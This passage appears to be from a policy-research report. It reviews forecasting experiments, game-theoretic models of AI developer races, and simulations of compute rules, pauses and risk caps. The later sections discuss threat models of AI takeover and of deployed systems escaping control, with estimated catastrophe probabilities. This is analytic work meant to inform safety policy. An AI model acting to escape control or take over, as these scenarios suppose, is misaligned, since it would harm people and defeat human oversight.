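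### The early experiments

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the Wharton business school on up to five problems each. One problem asked how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Students in the decomposed group instead estimated the US population, average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those families with a Polaroid, the packs each Polaroid owner used and the share of that film that was colour. They measured accuracy by the error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and if the true value is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both score 5.

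In the first set of classes, the median error ratio for the film problem was 21.1 for direct estimates and 2.1 for decomposed ones. Across all classes and problems, decomposed estimates were significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in one. They also produced fewer huge errors. On a question about US tobacco production, 64 percent of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 percent of decomposed ones.

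Splitting a question into parts helped more when the question was harder. Students could estimate the number of American families quite well without splitting the question, and splitting it made almost no difference. The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia's high schools had sent in for a radio contest. Splitting it reduced the median error ratio from 831 to 148 in one set of classes and from 351 to 185 in another. These are large improvements, but an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 148 is still useless for most purposes.

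The experimenters had written the breakdowns themselves, whereas someone forecasting AI policy has to devise one. In a small side test with two problems, 11 students who devised their own breakdowns did worse on both than 11 who were given one, though the differences were not significant. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic later found in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (1989) that people can learn to construct complete and useful breakdowns, but that a wrong fact in one can seriously bias the result.

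### When splitting a problem makes the answer worse

MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar experiment in 1988 with 16 problems, such as estimating the value of the cars imported into the United States in a year. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed the results by sorting the problems according to the size of the true answer and how much people's estimates varied. For the six problems with very large answers and wide disagreement, the typical error ratio of the group's average estimate fell from 99.3 to 3.0 with decomposition. For the five with smaller answers and more agreement, it rose from 1.8 to 2.3.

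MacGregor and Armstrong had sorted old data, so they also ran a new experiment with 280 people who answered advertisements in a University of Oregon newspaper. Four of its ten problems had answers of up to four digits, and the other six had answers of at least seven digits. In the table, the spread is the number of powers of ten between the 25th and 75th percentiles of people's estimates.

| Problem | True answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, decomposed | Spread, direct | Spread, decomposed |
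|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 1.00 | 2.14 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 1.62 | 1.74 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 | 2.30 | 0.37 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 1.36 | 1.85 |
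| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 2.00 | 1.09 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 1.18 | 1.72 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 3.30 | 0.89 |

Decomposition improved accuracy on five of the six problems with large answers and reduced it on three of the four with small ones. Only three of the five improvements were statistically significant on their own. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the problems with large answers as approximately 20-fold, but they subtracted one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

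Decomposition failed on the question about Argentine immigrants. People's estimates of each component varied as much as their direct estimates of the answer, so no component was easier to judge than the whole, and multiplying the estimates compounded the errors. One component was the US population, which the typical person got wrong by a factor of almost two. On the bank failures problem, people were very unsure of the answer and their direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten, yet decomposition nearly doubled the error. Great uncertainty about the whole therefore doesn't justify splitting it unless people also know more about the parts.

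### Deciding in advance whether to split

MacGregor and Armstrong turned their findings into a procedure. An analyst first asks people how much they know about the quantity. If they know little, the analyst has about 20 people estimate it directly, and considers decomposition if the average of the highest quarter of their estimates is at least one million. The analyst then compares how much people disagree about the whole, about the parts and about the recombined answer. If they disagree least about the whole, the analyst uses the direct estimate.

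The last step could work for AI policy because it doesn't require knowing the true answer. In the table above, the method with the narrower spread was also more accurate in nine of the ten problems. The exception was car accidents, where direct estimates had the narrower spread but the largest error in the experiment. Half of them fell between 100,000 and about 1.5 million, but the true number was 24 million. (The decomposed error of 1.86 for that problem cannot be right, because the reported quartiles imply at least 2.7, but the decomposed error was still far smaller than the direct error.) People who share a mistaken impression can agree closely, and this may well happen among AI forecasters who read the same few reports.

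MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends decomposition mainly for highly uncertain quantities, such as those in the millions or in an unfamiliar unit. The review advises using it only when people can estimate the components more accurately or confidently than the target. It also recommends combining estimates from several attempts and trying more than one breakdown. For example, a forecaster could break down the compute rule's effect by channel, and then again by how close a rival is to the leader. A large gap between the two results would show that at least one breakdown was wrong.

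In the 1994 experiment, estimating in parts reduced people's overconfidence only slightly. People who estimated directly expected 38.9 percent of their answers to be within 10 percent of the truth, but only 10.9 percent were. Those who estimated in parts expected 32.6 percent to be that close, but only 9.0 percent were.

Ranges have the same weakness. *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* describes two experiments in which advanced programming students estimated how long their own projects would take. Almost half of the actual times fell in the 1 percent tails of the students' estimated distributions, where hardly any should have, and splitting projects into subtasks did not help. If AI experts are similarly overconfident about each multiplier in a risk model, the worked example's one-in-four chance of harm understates the uncertainty.

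### Splitting probabilities

Most of these experiments concerned quantities that could be in the billions, but the risk of catastrophe is a probability, which cannot exceed 1. The evidence on probabilities is mixed. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. When the students judged each answer under several conditions and a formula combined those judgments, the resulting probabilities were more accurate and changed less when the students repeated the questionnaire. The proposed explanation is that combining conditional probabilities cancels random errors and moderates overly extreme judgments.

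Results were less encouraging for forecasts of real events. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) asked 36 people for the probabilities of compound events, such as one thing happening and then another. They also asked for the separate and conditional probabilities and combined these by formula. The combined forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, where good calibration means that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. They were also no better at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not.

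Adding up the effects of several causes has somewhat better support. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who describe an experiment in which several special events disturbed a data series at once. People forecast the series more accurately when they estimated each event's effect separately than when they estimated the combined effect. This resembles a policy acting through several channels, although the forecasters had past data to work from. Lawrence and colleagues also cite a warning that decomposition may reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if answering many questions tires people out.

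### Forecasting what a rival will do

The compute rule's effect on competition depends on how rivals respond. In April 2019, Gomez and colleagues tested a way of forecasting other people's decisions with 96 participants in Spain. The participants estimated the chances of three events happening within 30 days: Theresa May calling an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive announcing a cannabis-based drink, and Rafael Nadal entering a hard-court tournament.

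After giving a direct forecast, each participant estimated the decision-maker's chance of success, s, and the minimum chance of success at which that person would act, m. For a developer deciding whether to race, s would be its chance of winning and m the chance it would need to make racing worthwhile. The researchers then turned these two numbers into a forecast with four rules:

- Under strict expected-utility maximisation, the person certainly acts if s is greater than m and certainly doesn't if it is smaller.
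- Under the ratio rule, the probability of acting is s/(s + m).
- Under the logit rule, it is e^s/(e^s + e^m).
- The adversarial risk analysis rule treats s and m as uncertain and estimates the chance that s is really the larger. The less a participant claimed to know about the subject, the closer the forecast moves to 50 percent.

The probability depends heavily on the choice of rule. With invented values of 0.4 for s and 0.6 for m, the strict rule gives a probability of zero, the ratio rule 40 percent and the logit rule 45 percent.

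Gomez and colleagues compared the forecasts by Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The strict rule did worse than direct forecasts, while the other three did better. All four rules used the same pairs of answers, so only the formula determined whether decomposition beat direct forecasts.

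Some of the improvement probably came from making forecasts more moderate. Because s and m lie between 0 and 1, the logit rule can only produce probabilities between 27 and 73 percent, which protects a poor forecaster from very bad scores. Consistent with this, the combining rules tended to help the worst forecasters and harm the best, and about half of the forecasts under each rule still scored worse than 0.25. The experiment covered only three events, so its 288 forecasts are weak evidence of how the rules would perform on others.

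Thinking about the parts may help even without a formula. Participants gave their direct forecast again at the end, and among those who changed it, the average Brier score improved by 0.05. But about 70 percent kept their original forecast, including many whose own answers contradicted each other. Such contradictions appeared in roughly 30 percent of the initial forecasts, where a participant thought someone would probably act but rated that person's chance of success below the minimum that person would accept, or the reverse.

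### Language models

Researchers can test decomposition on many more questions if AI systems do the forecasting. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language models write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, over a third of them about regulation or US government policy. On a subset, they had a model forecast sub-questions before answering the main one, and its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. For comparison, switching from GPT-5 to the stronger Gemini 3 Pro improved the score on the full set from 0.149 to 0.134.

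This result supports using sub-questions, but it is weaker evidence for a risk model. The answers to the sub-questions informed a final judgment, and no formula combined them. Bosse and colleagues also describe the sub-questions as additional research effort, so some of the gain may have come from the extra work. Every question also resolved within about three months.

Estimating in parts also requires choosing the right sub-questions. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would disagree on. The researchers then generated many forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games and 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and compared forecasts of the same event in pairs to find the actual disagreements. The predicted and actual disagreements overlapped less than randomly shuffled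 sets would have.

For one basketball game, a model predicted that the forecasts would depend on free throws, but one point they actually differed on was whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The models were given the same scouting reports that the forecasts were based on, so missing information doesn't explain the failure in the basketball games.

The experiment suggests that a forecaster could start by collecting several independent overall judgments of a policy instead of listing channels, then find the assumptions on which the judgments differ and turn those into the questions. Those differences may not decide the outcome, because every forecast may make the same mistake about something important. None of these experiments tested this approach with human experts.

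*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) also compared holistic and decomposed judgments, but in a task much further from forecasting. AI judges decided whether a reference text supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. On two of three datasets, judging the answer as a whole was more accurate than checking its claims one by one, by 7 to 16 percentage points on one and 2 to 7 on the other. Checking the answer's claims was less accurate because an incomplete answer can consist entirely of true claims. On the first of these datasets, listing the claims in the reference and checking whether the answer covered each one was more accurate than holistic judging by 12.5 to 21 points.

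These percentages do not show how well decomposition would work for AI risk, because an AI judge that is given the correct answer does not have to estimate anything uncertain. The reason for the failure is still relevant, since checking every multiplier in a risk model in the same way would not reveal a channel the model had left out.

### How far the results carry over to AI policy

The laboratory problems had formulas that were true by definition. For example, the number of families is the population living in families divided by the average family size, so the answer can be wrong only if an input is wrong. No formula that is true by definition connects months of delay to the probability of catastrophe, so the formula in the worked example could be wrong even if every input were right. Of the experiments above, the one on rivals' decisions is closest to this situation, and in that experiment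 decomposing the problem with a poor formula gave worse estimates than not decomposing it.

The components differ just as much. A student estimating film sales had everyday experience of families and cameras, but no expert has seen how the hazard from misaligned AI changes with another year of preparation. Some intermediate variables, such as the share of compute spent on safety, are more like the laboratory components. But the links between these variables and risk resemble the Argentine immigrants problem, where people knew no more about the parts than about the whole. The experiments therefore give more support for breaking down the question of how a policy would change AI development than for breaking down the question of how those changes would affect risk.

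Decomposition produced its largest gains where people had no feel for the scale of the answer and guessed wrong by factors of ten or a hundred. The effect of an AI policy may not be that kind of quantity. Someone who thinks a major policy would remove between a tenth and a half of the risk is uncertain only by a factor of five. But a minor rule might lower the probability of catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point, and people may be as bad at judging numbers that small as they are at judging billions. MacGregor and Armstrong expected this but tested only large numbers. If they are right, decomposition may be more useful for narrow measures, such as a reporting requirement, than for a policy meant to transform the industry.

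Publishing the parts also lets other people change them, which does not always improve a forecast. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, let online workers adjust computer forecasts of Walmart sales. Showing them the components, such as the trend and the weekly cycle, reduced harmful changes. The most harmful changes came when workers could edit the components directly. The workers had little training, and AI experts might do better. However, later sales showed which of the workers' edits were mistakes, and estimates of AI risk lack that check.

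## Formal models of racing and the number of developers

An expert may be able to judge whether a policy would leave three frontier developers instead of four. Judging how much that would change the risk is harder, because nobody has seen an AI race end. Theorists model the race as a game. They specify what each developer wants, knows and can do, then work out how self-interested developers would behave. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own. They then solve the game again with one more or one fewer developer to predict how the risk would change.

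### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) sets out a game that many later papers start from. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

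A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A team can overtake most rivals by skimping on safety when µ is small, but skimping gains little when µ is large, because differences in capability then decide the race.

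Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the gain is εse/µ. But the team wins with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

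s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if µ/(en) is above 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team's own carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. In the first case, weak teams skimp and strong ones don't need to. In the second, extra safety makes the leader easier to overtake, so it is only as careful as it can be without tempting the runner-up to cut its own safety and compete. The risk therefore depends on the gap in capability between them. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for an enmity of 0.5 and two invented values of µ:

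| What each team knows | µ | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 63% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 53% |
| No one's capability | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 4 | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Everyone's | 4 | 12% | 17% |

In the fifth row, adding a third team lowers the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only a weak team skimps on safety, so a disaster requires a weak winner. The best of three teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With the same inputs, however, five teams bring the risk back up to 4.0 percent.

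Enmity can matter more than the number of teams. In the first row, adding a third team raises the risk from zero to 33 percent, but doubling the enmity between two teams raises it to 50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. But a merger that left two very hostile developers could be riskier than keeping three that tolerated one another.

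### Why two rivals may be the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about adding developers. In its model, N developers each choose how loosely to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any developer chooses. A developer with tighter restrictions than that would lower its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all developers choose the same level of restriction.

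With more developers, each one gains less from loosening its restrictions a little. The increase in its chance of winning is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The harm it expects from doing so hardly changes, because, as Polborn writes, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die", so its incentive to loosen them weakens. Adding teams has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' game with no information, because the gain from skimping on safety stays the same while the expected harm to each team falls.

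If the risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

P = 1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)]

where π is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how strongly an advantage in technology decides the contest. For π = 0.1 and α = 3, the risk is 6.7 percent with two developers and 6.1 percent with three. The result requires π to be no greater than 1, and it assumes that developers manage to settle on the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too.

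The formula also overstates the benefit of having many developers when the contest is very decisive, because it ensures only that no developer would gain from a small increase in recklessness. For ten developers and α = 30, it gives a risk of 21 percent, but at that level of recklessness any one of them would gain by loosening its restrictions by a further 10 percent. The lowest level at which no developer would gain from any increase carries a risk of about 34 percent, still below the 42 percent for two developers.

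In this game, the risk depends more on which developer leaves the race than on how many remain, because the common level of recklessness depends only on the developer that values winning most. In an invented example, one of three developers has π = 0.1 and the other two have 0.05. The risk rises from 6.1 to 6.7 percent if one of the less eager developers leaves, but falls to 3.5 percent if the most eager one does.

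### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that more firms make the race more dangerous. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across a wide range of tasks. Each firm has limited resources and must divide them between safety and speed, whereas restraint in the 2025 game makes a technology weaker but uses up nothing. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they spend a larger share of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

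Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. In an account of the work by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. This could explain why company leaders warn about AI while investing heavily in it, and why some ask for regulation that would also bind their competitors.

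The effect of limits on compute depends on the same critical size. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the industry is below the critical size, it can also lower the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical size, it raises that chance. A cap on compute could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

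An additional developer can still lower the risk in this model if it is a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. Such a project offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful. A firm that credibly commits to going slowly has a similar effect on its rivals. Two policies that each add one frontier developer could therefore have opposite effects on risk, depending on which developer they add.

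Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens when the price of compute changes. Developers buy compute and divide it between performance, which wins the race, and safety. Output in each case follows a power law:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

Here safety means the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable, which is one form of "safety tax". For identical developers, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

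If a developer halves both kinds of compute, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 0.5^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds rise by 19 percent when θ is 1.5 and fall by 16 percent when θ is 0.5. A tax on compute therefore helps if systems get harder to make safe quickly enough as they get stronger, and otherwise does harm. The compute rule differs from a tax because it moves compute into safety work instead of making all compute more expensive.

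Jensen and colleagues don't let developers enter or leave the race, but a large enough subsidy to one developer has nearly the same effect as the others leaving, because they become practically unable to compete. The subsidised developer can also afford to spend heavily on safety, so the risk falls toward zero. A small subsidy can raise the risk, because the race continues and the rivals may cut corners on safety to keep up. This can happen even when the subsidised developer is somewhat more concerned about safety than the others.

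The favourable result assumes that the winner's reward doesn't depend on performance. A developer that wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake would have a reason to rush even without competitors. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computing equilibria for many combinations of inputs, but did not prove them in general.

### When a safety rule improves a race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, compare what developers choose with what would be best for them as a group. In their game, ignoring safety makes a developer s times as fast, but with probability p the developer suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning the most rather than calculate an equilibrium.

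When the prize is close, going unsafe multiplies developers' rate of winnings by s, but they keep only a share 1 − p on average. As a group, they therefore do better by being safe if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. With two developers, copying leads to safe behaviour only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe development is 50 percent faster, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When p is between 33 and 78 percent, a rule helps, because developers behave unsafely although all would gain if everyone were safe. Above 78 percent they are safe without a rule, and below 33 percent a rule leaves them worse off.

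That lower threshold counts only the developers' own payoffs. A catastrophe would also harm people with no share in the winnings, so a rule could be worthwhile at a much smaller p. Han and colleagues consider setbacks that spread to other developers, and find little change when the prize is close. When the prize is distant, they find conditions in which developers are more cautious than is best for themselves and tighter monitoring makes them worse off.

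With more developers, a rule is useful over a wider range of setback probabilities. For N developers, the upper threshold is 1 − 1/(s × N × H), where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. At the same speed advantage, the threshold rises from 78 percent for two developers to 88 for three and 94 for five, because a larger group is more likely to include a developer that skimps on safety and wins. A third developer would turn a careful race into a reckless one if the setback probability were 80 percent, but would change nothing at 50 percent, because two developers would already be reckless.

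### A race measured in months

The quantities in these games have no obvious counterparts in company accounts. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses terms closer to those of forecasters. It models the period from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research. A larger share gets the lab to the end of this period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. In the model, a one-year head start makes a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the commercial prize 2.5 times as high.

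In equilibrium, racing labs stop slowing down when one more month of delay for all of them would reduce the industry's cumulative hazard by

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × Π/(Π + N × B)

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, Π is the prize, and B is what each lab is worth without it. The number of labs, N, enters twice. Each lab counts only one Nth of the hazard, and each additional lab is another rival from which it can take the prize. A rule that set one research share for every lab would instead continue the delay until a month was worth only r, or 0.25 percent. Gan gives these results for racing labs:

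| Labs | Reduction in hazard needed to justify another month | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A fifth lab adds no risk in the model, because four labs already spend everything on capability research except the 5 percent reserved for safety. When the probabilities are converted to cumulative hazards, going from three labs to two multiplies the hazard by 0.54, going from four to three multiplies it by 0.82, and going from five to four multiplies it by 1. A forecaster who applied the same multiplier to every departure would therefore misstate the effect of at least some of them.

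These results assume that three labs moving at a given speed are together no more dangerous than one. If each lab adds its own full hazard, the reward for speed peaks at three labs, and a fourth makes each lab slightly more careful. Total risk still rises with each added lab in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs, because there is a larger number of dangerous systems.

In Gan's model, the compute rule raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, a hazard multiplier of 0.55. The benefit would be larger if the labs didn't respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute. To do this they stop serving customers, which costs them nothing because the model leaves out customer revenue. That response would be much more expensive for real companies.

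Restraining a single lab reduces risk far less than applying the same limit to every lab. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the share that would be best for the industry, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Applying that limit to all three lowers the risk to 6 percent. When the restraint on one lab is small, its rivals slow down if the prize is large relative to a lab's other value and speed up otherwise.

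In this model, if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. The compute rule's publication requirement might therefore weaken the incentive to race, although it also shrinks the leader's margin. But the rule covers only the reserved compute, and Gan notes that delayed releases and private research would restore some of the incentive. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also use the published findings.

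### What developers know about their rivals

In Armstrong and colleagues' game, teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds instead that secrecy makes restraint harder. It models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Catastrophe becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. If firms can hide their progress until they deploy it, a firm that breaks an informal truce can build a larger lead before the other reacts.

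The two results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level only once. They can learn that the race is close, but they cannot use that information to enforce restraint because they cannot respond to what a rival does later. A policy requiring developers to report their internal capabilities is therefore more likely to help if those developers can keep responding to each other's choices.

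Fudenberg and Koh also find that greater danger can make firms more careful. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. When it is high, firms can sustain restraint and will not race forever. At intermediate levels, both outcomes are equilibria, so identical firms facing the same danger may race or hold back depending on what each expects the other to do. A forecaster could then measure every input to such a model correctly and still not know which would happen.

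Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait in order to learn from a competitor's experiments. Removing that competitor would take away the chance to learn from its mistakes.

### The sign of the link and its size

The table gives the effect of adding a developer. Removing one has the opposite effect if everything else stays the same.

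| Model | Effect of one more developer on risk | What reverses or removes the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually raises it | Teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than skimping |
| Polborn | Lowers it once there are two | The newcomer values winning much more than the others do |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Raises it | The newcomer is a cautious public project |
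| Jensen and colleagues | Number held fixed, but sidelining rivals with a large subsidy lowers risk | The subsidy is too small to sideline them |
| Han and colleagues | Raises it over a range of setback probabilities | Setbacks are so unlikely that developers are already reckless, or so likely that they stay careful |
| Gan | Raises it up to four labs | Every lab publishes its capability findings at once |

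Most of these models support the usual view that fewer developers are safer. Before accepting it, an expert should establish whether the danger comes only from the winner's system or from every developer's, whether the departing developer was more reckless than those that remain, and what happens to its compute. If a competitor buys the company, its chips stay in the race, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where the pool of compute is fixed. If a regulator shuts it down and nobody else gets the chips, total compute falls, as in Gan's model when a lab leaves.

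The models do not give a reliable estimate of the effect's size. The examples above imply that going from three developers to two multiplies the hazard by 0.54 in Gan's model and by 1.10 in Polborn's. In the game of Armstrong and colleagues, when teams know only their own capability, the same change multiplies it by 0.83 if µ is 1 and by 1.51 if µ is 4. Nobody has measured µ, enmity or the decisiveness of the contest for real AI companies. Gan chose the value of a head start so that three racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. Halving that value lowers the risk from 75 to 49 percent, slightly more than removing a lab does.

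Forecasts of how rivals would react to a product launch could make some of these inputs less uncertain. Models of a single lab don't need these inputs because they replace the rival with a deadline, but they cannot show how the rival would respond. Models with several developers make other simplifications. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its race has only two identical players and that safety knowledge grows at a rate they cannot influence. Such a model cannot show how a policy would affect competition by changing how much developers invest in safety.

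An expert who uses these models should therefore give a wide range for the competition multiplier. For example, if the median multiplier for losing the third developer is 0.8 and its log standard deviation is 0.4 (both invented numbers), there is about a 29 percent chance that the loss raises the hazard.

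## Simulations of delay and safety research

Models of racing predict how developers would respond to a policy, but a forecaster also needs to know how much an extra month of preparation or an extra unit of safety research would lower the hazard. The most detailed calculations of this start from proposals that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development, and the AI Futures Project spent most of a week working out how a government might pace it.

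### Four ways to slow development

| Option | Example of the rule | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute must serve outside customers | Growth in the capability of the best models |
| Compute minimums | At least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Compute left for capability research |
| Age limit on research models | Companies may use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier | Capability of the AI that helps build its successor |
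| Risk cap | No company may run more than a 1 percent existential risk per month | The assessed risk itself |

The 25 percent minimum for safety research is the compute rule from earlier sections. Adding a minimum for customers leaves only 5 percent of compute for capability research, so the two together slow development much more than the safety minimum would alone.

The project regards the pause as a stopgap that a government could impose with little preparation. The government would then choose either the compute minimums or the age limit, and work toward the risk cap, which takes longest to prepare. The age limit would barely slow a company whose models improve gradually, because a nine-month-old model would be almost as useful as a new one. It would matter much more if AI were rapidly speeding up its own development. The project therefore hopes that people who doubt this will happen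 would accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

### What a 1 percent monthly cap adds up to

In the project's example, a cap lowers the risk of AI takeover from 75 to around 40 percent. The example's timetable, which the project calls highly uncertain, has AI at full speed taking 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to a system that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a period known as the takeoff. The project says that with three frontier companies, a 40 percent risk means an average of roughly 1 percent per company per month.

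These figures are consistent only if the takeoff is short. If each of three companies runs a 1 percent risk per month, the chance of getting through a month without catastrophe is 0.99³, or 0.970. The total risk reaches 40 percent after about 17 months, which is less than the takeoff would last at full speed. If the cap stretched the takeoff to 30 months, using the whole year China would need to catch up, the total risk would be about 60 percent. Keeping it to 40 percent would require an average monthly risk of 0.57 percent per company. The project gives its figures only "roughly", which may account for the difference, but a regulator who wrote 1 percent into law would be allowing much more risk than the example suggests.

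Even the lower figure is very high by the standards of other industries. The project notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 1 percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour.

### State risk, step risk and safety knowledge

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) turns the project's example into a simulation of a single lab during the takeoff. It represents the rival only as a deadline that requires the lab to reach each level of capability no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

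At full speed, the lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of the compute used for it and with the capability of the lab's own models, which make research ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff.

These assumptions are enough to calculate the delay from a limit on capability research. If that research gets a constant x percent of compute, the takeoff lasts t months, where

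2^(t/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

At 50 percent, t is 18. The project's compute minimums leave 5 percent for capability research, and the safety work counts as another 5, so x is 10 and the takeoff lasts 28 months, a delay of 10 months. If safety work did not advance capability, x would be 5 and the takeoff would last 33 months, past the deadline.

The hazard in any month depends on the lab's capability, its pace and what it has learned about safety:

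hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state risk, the danger per month of operating a system at the current level of capability. A deployed system gets more chances to escape control the longer it runs. The step risk, k, is the danger per unit of capability gained, because each stronger system has properties that nobody has seen before. Gan compares state risk to the cold and thin air on a mountain, which endanger a climber for every day spent high up, and step risk to the danger of falling, which depends on the distance climbed.

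Slowing down adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gain in capability carries a step risk of 0.10 and takes ten months at a state risk of 0.01 a month, for a total hazard of 0.20. If the same gain takes 20 months, the total rises to 0.30, so the delay helps only if safety research during the extra time cuts that total by more than a third.

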